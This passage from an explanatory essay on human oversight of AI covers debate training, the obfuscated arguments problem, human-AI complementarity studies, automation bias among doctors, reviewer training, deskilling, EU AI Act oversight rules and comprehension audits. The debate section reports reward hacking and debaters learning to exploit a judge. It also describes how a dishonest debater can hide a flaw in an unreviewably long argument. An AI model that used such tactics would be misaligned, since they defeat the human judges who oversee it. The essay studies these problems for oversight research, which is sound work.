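The larger gain that Carro and colleagues found is weak evidence that debate helps. Their debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had guessed at random after the debate. Its final accuracy was 57.6% (53 of 92 people), which is not clearly better than guessing. The single-adviser group had less room to improve because it started at about 50%, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

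Combining several people's judgements produced a stronger result. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Letting the judges discuss their answers did not improve accuracy further.

Training AI systems through debate requires far more judgements than people can provide, so developers may use weaker AI models as judges. The results for AI judges are mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may be due to chance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings, debate made a model less likely to learn to score well without doing better work. It also warns that unless developers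 restrict the debaters, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of training with debate, meaning that the debaters would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of telling the truth.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest side being able to show the judge where the other side's argument goes wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can present an argument with so many steps that the opponent cannot find the flaw, despite knowing that it must contain one.

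Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a certain 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The opponent knows the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper half, and claims that neither half contains an actual factor. To expose the lie, the opponent has to say which half does, and the debate continues with that half.

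But finding the half that contains the factor is part of factoring the number, which neither debater can do. The opponent has to guess, and guess again after each of more than 3,000 further splits, until one candidate is left and the judge can test it by division. That candidate will almost certainly not be a factor, so the dishonest debater will seem to have been right. Questioning the dishonest debater would not help, since it doesn't know where the factor is either.

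In this case the opponent could explain the fast test to the judge instead. The problem is serious for questions where the judge could not follow any such shortcut. If the judge rejected every long argument that the opponent called flawed without saying where, a dishonest opponent could defeat any long honest argument.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a solution called prover–estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, but does not have to find the flaw. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The debate then moves to that smaller claim, which the prover breaks down further. This repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge.

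In the example, the estimator can say that each half has roughly a 50% chance of containing the smaller factor, and that if one half doesn't contain it, the other almost certainly does. Together, these imply that the number is not prime. The prover does not know where the factor is, so it cannot reliably improve on these estimates, and its ignorance no longer helps it win.

This solution assumes that an honest prover can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the estimates. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 10,000 independent steps are all correct. The conclusion has a 37% chance of being true if each step has a 99.99% chance of being correct, but a 99% chance if each step has a 99.9999% chance. An estimator that cannot distinguish 99.99% from 99.9999% therefore cannot judge the conclusion. The method suits claims with several independent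 lines of support better than claims that rest on a long chain of reasoning where any mistake invalidates the conclusion, as in many mathematical proofs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result is theoretical, and the experiments with human judges described above used ordinary debate. Even in theory, the result does not make debate safe on its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that one proposed safety argument for debate needs a trustworthy reward signal as well as assumptions about obfuscated arguments and how training proceeds.

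### Several answers, or a task in parts

AI can also help reviewers without acting as a critic or a debate opponent. Rishub Jain, who had worked on the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments, led two studies in 2026 that tested two such methods on a wider range of tasks. One method shows people several possible answers, so they have an alternative if the AI's top answer is wrong. The other divides a question into subtasks, so people can concentrate on the parts where the AI's confidence is low.

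*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested both methods on questions where the AI, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. On 122 such questions, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% after seeing the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. The AI alone was right 37.7% of the time. People improved mostly by accepting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

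Dividing the task did not produce this imbalance. It helped people find facts and answer questions about long texts, but it didn't help them detect deception. The AI might divide a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and nobody would then be asked whether its assistant was being deceptive. The results for each type of task come from at most a few dozen questions.

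Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed in October with a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, plans that might be unsafe, and records of AI systems that might be lying or sabotaging their work. Three people judged each item without help, three judged it with several candidate answers, and three judged it with subtasks. The most common answer in each group counted as that group's verdict.

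People without help were about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (62.5% versus 65.3%), but the two often made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

In the first method, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with reasons for them, but did not say how confident it was. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the task, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help. The figures for items the AI got right are approximate because they are calculated from the other results.

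| Method | Items | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by at most two points, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On the measures from the first section, the candidate answers raised the objection threshold (c) from about 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered sensitivity (d′) from about 0.4 to 0.2. The subtasks raised the threshold from about 0.6 to 1.0 and barely changed sensitivity. These values are rough, partly because some questions had more than two answers, so a person could reject the AI's answer and still be wrong. They suggest that neither method made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

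The effect also appeared with detailed unsafe plans. People recognised 89.7% of these without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, though they became better at recognising safe plans with help.

People often failed to pick the right answer even when it was shown to them. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Among people who chose one of the candidates, only 11% picked the right one in a lie-detection task, and 16% in a task about which of two responses a user had preferred. Both figures are worse than chance. People did not know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they cannot simply have deferred to its ranking. They may have found the reasons for the wrong answer more convincing, or shared the misconception behind it.

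The subtasks left people less to do than intended. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly reviewing the AI's work again in smaller pieces. This may be why subtasks reduced people's corrections here but not in the earlier study. However, Xu and colleagues say in one place that their participants saw the AI's proposed answers and in another that they did not.

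Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot establish that people were randomly assigned to them, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Some groups were also small; only 11 people judged the plans without help. The AI answers used for scoring came from separate runs. On two of the eight question sets, the AI could search the web in those runs but not when it was helping people, which may have made its help worse. The fall in corrections is large and appears with both methods, but we cannot tell from this study how much of the fall the help caused.

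They also tried to use the differences between people's and AI's mistakes by having both answer and then choosing between the answers, mostly by confidence. For each of 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and helpers, they used the selection rule that turned out best once the results were known. Accuracy was still on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better of the two alone, because confidence was too weak a guide to which of them was right.

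For future work, Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking experiments, or asking for their judgement before showing them any advice.

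## Whether expertise and training help people catch errors

Besides giving reviewers explanations, critiques and debates, an organisation can hire more experienced reviewers or train the ones it has. Experience helps people resist wrong advice, though far from completely, and using AI may weaken their expertise. Training is quicker to provide, but there is less evidence that it works.

### Experienced doctors and wrong advice

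Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, the system was simulated, and the first ten suggestions were all correct to build the radiologists' trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating.

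| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the groups scored almost the same. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. In the Radiological Society of North America's news release *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch said this surprised him.

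These figures give rough estimates of sensitivity (d′) and the objection threshold (c). A radiologist who changes a right suggestion ends up wrong, so the false alarm rate is 100% minus the figure in the middle column. If a right answer after a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, d′ was about 0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The threshold was about 0.8 for the first two groups and 0.5 for the very experienced. Experience seems to have made radiologists better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones and somewhat readier to object. The true catch rates are higher than the ones used here, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong rating.

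The inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they overturned right ones. Accepting all 40 suggestions would have yielded 70% accuracy, while the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would have scored higher by always deferring, but then their review would have served no purpose.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that includes this comparison, in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a vessel branches off,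 as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a vessel).

Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The three groups did about equally well alone, so the advantage of experience appeared only when the AI gave wrong advice. But each figure comes from just 30 readings, and the very experienced readers may simply have seen these harmless features many times before.

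In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the gains, and having the model reason step by step did not restore them. Hospitals therefore have the strongest reason to give AI to novices, who may also be the least able to catch its errors.

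Being a doctor is not enough to protect people from an AI's errors, even when they have evidence that it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments in which physicians received an AI system's wrong classifications. In the first, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups of patients, and in the second it did not work for either. In both experiments, the physicians trusted the classifications and did not use the available information to override them. In the second, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless.

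### General lessons about AI

Some training teaches people how AI systems work and why they make mistakes, but not where a particular system is likely to fail. This might make people more willing to object. But since such a general warning applies equally to every answer, it can help them tell wrong answers from right ones only if it prompts them to use knowledge they already have.

Short lessons seem to help only some people. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, randomly assigned people to different brief tutorials, or to none, before they made decisions with a model's help. The tutorials made people less likely to over-rely on the model in cases unlike those it had learned from, but only if they were already fairly good at the task. Knowing that a model may fail on unfamiliar cases is more useful to someone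 who can then work out the answer themselves.

People can still be misled by wrong advice after a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

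Graders who did not know which doctors had seen the errors scored each doctor's reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the adjusted drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

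The trial shows that doctors can take a substantial course on AI and still be misled. The course may still have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison and the doctors might have done even worse without it. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give trained and untrained doctors the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and report separately how often each group rejected the right advice and the wrong advice. Otherwise, a course that only made doctors more suspicious could seem to have improved their judgement.

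### Learning where a particular system fails

Training can also give people practice with a particular AI system and show them where it makes mistakes. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. Their simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others.

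Fifty people worked through nine training questions. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic. They then wrote a lesson about when to trust the AI. Only 25 wrote the right lessons. Others wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, or that had nothing to do with its actual weaknesses.

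Everyone then took a 15-question test, answering each question themselves or letting the AI answer it. The trained participants had to decide without seeing the AI's answer. A comparison group of 50 people had no training but saw the AI's answer before deciding. Scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Questions | With training | Without training |
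|---|---|---|
| All | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Answered by the person | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The training improved people's scores on the questions they kept for themselves, but they still gave the AI many questions that it got wrong. By my estimate from the published averages, they kept about 49% of the questions the AI would have got wrong and 40% of those it would have got right, a sensitivity of only about 0.2. The group without training kept about 61% and 39%, a sensitivity of about 0.6. Only the untrained group could see the AI's answers, so this is not a fair test of the training, but it suggests that seeing a particular answer can be more useful than knowing the system's general strengths and weaknesses.

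People who had written the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the others who had the training scored 53.5, but the first group may have been more capable or careful to begin with. Even they did not follow their own lessons consistently. Someone who applied the lessons perfectly would have left the AI only questions it could answer, but the AI correctly answered only about half of the questions they left to it.

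Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore stopped asking people to work out the lessons themselves. Their software looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. One group might be pictures of uncongested highways at night. Trainees try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and read the description and a recommendation to trust or ignore the AI in such cases. They later repeat the examples they got wrong.

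In one experiment, people decided whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light. The AI was right 78% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time when there were one to four traffic lights. People alone were right 72% of the time. Training made people and the AI together 5.2% more accurate. In another experiment, with exam questions and GPT-3.5, the training had no effect, and showing people the recommendations without training made their results worse.

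A gain in overall accuracy doesn't show whether people caught more errors or only accepted more correct answers. Teaching people when to ignore the AI also depends on finding cases where they do better than it does, since ignoring it elsewhere would make the results worse. The more tasks a system does better than people, the fewer such cases there are to teach. Trainers also need an answer key to find these cases, and may have to repeat the search when the developer updates the system.

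An interface can flag doubtful answers as they appear, as an alternative to teaching people where to expect errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial with AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

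The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a general warning, a signal that varies from case to case can raise sensitivity as well as change the threshold, but the overall score does not separate the two effects. The reviewer also now depends on the models that set the traffic light. Those models had to spot errors that the researchers had planted in ChatGPT's advice. They might be less likely to spot an error that ChatGPT makes on its own, because they may share the misconception behind it.

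### Learning from a system that is better than everyone

Teaching people the task itself would narrow the gap in competence and help them recognise more errors. Reviewers normally learn from more skilled people, but this cannot close the gap when the system is better than every person. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract knowledge from the program and teach it to people.

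AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. Each pattern was a possible chess concept, but many would be familiar to people or impossible to teach. So they kept only those that were poorly represented in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. A concept counted as learnable if the examples helped the weaker version choose the same moves as the full version in new positions.

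Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally they tried new positions. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's moves than before, which suggests that the best human players can learn at least some of a superhuman system's concepts.

The experiment had four participants and no comparison group, so part of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or to the exercise. It also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so it measured whether the grandmasters learned to agree with the system, not whether they could catch its errors. A Go player who has learned to appreciate move 37 may still be unable to distinguish it from the mistakes AlphaGo made two games later.

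Reviewers who learn from an AI system may pick up its misconceptions along with its insights, and so make more of the same errors. A good course for reviewers would include the system's known mistakes as well as its best work, but someone or something must first identify those mistakes.

### Losing skills through use

Some researchers try to bring people closer to the level of AI systems, but using those systems may make people less competent. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, argues that people stay competent through practice, and that AI takes over the work that gives them this practice. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

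The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help detect these growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

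Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but other things may also have changed. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Nobody knew how many patients had an adenoma, so the study measured how often doctors found one, not what share they missed.

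The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period, even though randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that AI no longer made up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

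Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Doctors may instead have got used to the system pointing out suspicious areas, and searched less actively when it was off. Researchers could test this by showing them recordings of the growths they missed. If the doctors recognised the growths immediately, they had lost a habit of attention, which might be easier to restore than knowledge.

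Experiments also suggest that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI saved no significant amount of time on average, and were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills a person needs to review AI-written code. The experiments were about learning something new, so they do not show that experienced developers forget what they already know.

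People can also get better at reviewing AI output with practice, as the raters in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments probably did. Whether using AI builds or erodes competence may depend on whether people still do the difficult part themselves and find out if they were right. The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots must spend time flying without the autopilot. An organisation would also learn from this what its reviewers can still do.

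### What the EU AI Act assumes

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine) and override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

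Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, made the main criticism of such rules before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and lets institutions blame the overseer. Green wants public bodies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plans and reject them.

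A defender of the Act could reply that Article 26 makes competent oversight a condition of using a system, rather than assuming that competent overseers exist, so an organisation that cannot find one should not use the system. The radiology experiments also suggest that requiring competence is worthwhile, since very experienced readers resisted wrong advice much better than novices. Human oversight is also only one of the Act's safeguards, alongside requirements for accuracy and risk management.

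This is a good defence of the wording, but it works in practice only if somebody checks whether overseers are competent. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires overseers to be tested. A hospital could appoint experienced doctors, send them on a 20-hour course and reasonably believe that it had complied. The experiments by Dratsch and Qazi give little reason to think that those doctors would catch most of the system's errors. Knowing about automation bias may help them, but they still wouldn't know which outputs to distrust.

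For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's carelessness, but much less against a false match that looks convincing to both, since their errors are then not independent.

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, recommends requiring randomised trials of whether people can oversee each high-risk application. If a trial showed that oversight could not prevent a system's biases from causing harm, nobody should use the system in its current form. This would answer much of Green's criticism, because approval would depend on which errors overseers actually catch. But a trial needs known correct answers, so it would be hardest to run where the system is better than every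 available expert.

### Auditing people's understanding

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing whether people understand AI-written work before a company builds on it. The proposal is for companies that increasingly use AI to develop new AI models. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

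In a comprehension audit, independent experts with long-term access to the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training. They study it before telling the people responsible that they have chosen it, and then question those people in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The people responsible have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one of them must have understood each important aspect when they approved the work, and auditors should discount anything those people learned afterwards.

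A serious gap in understanding of the design, code or research process leads to a failing grade, though nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally knows. After a failing grade, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the people responsible can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

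Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share f of all the work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A small number of random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, while isolated gaps take many more to find.

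A comprehension audit needs auditors who can recognise a good explanation, so they must be experts themselves, but they don't have to establish whether every result is correct, as they would when auditing the system's accuracy. The audit may also encourage reviewers to be more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

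However, people who understand a piece of work may still miss its errors. An engineer can explain a design well and overlook a mistake in one line of the code. To test how well the audit predicts whether teams catch errors, companies could plant errors in AI-produced work and compare how many are caught by teams that passed the audit and by teams that failed it.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If they are right, people could pass most audits by taking more time, and the audits would mainly slow development to a pace people can follow, much as Bainbridge suggested for automatic control systems. The audits would delay development more when work is correct but nobody fully understands it, as with the Yang–Mills proof when the committee accepted it. A company that followed the rule strictly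 would have to stop building on such work until somebody understood it.
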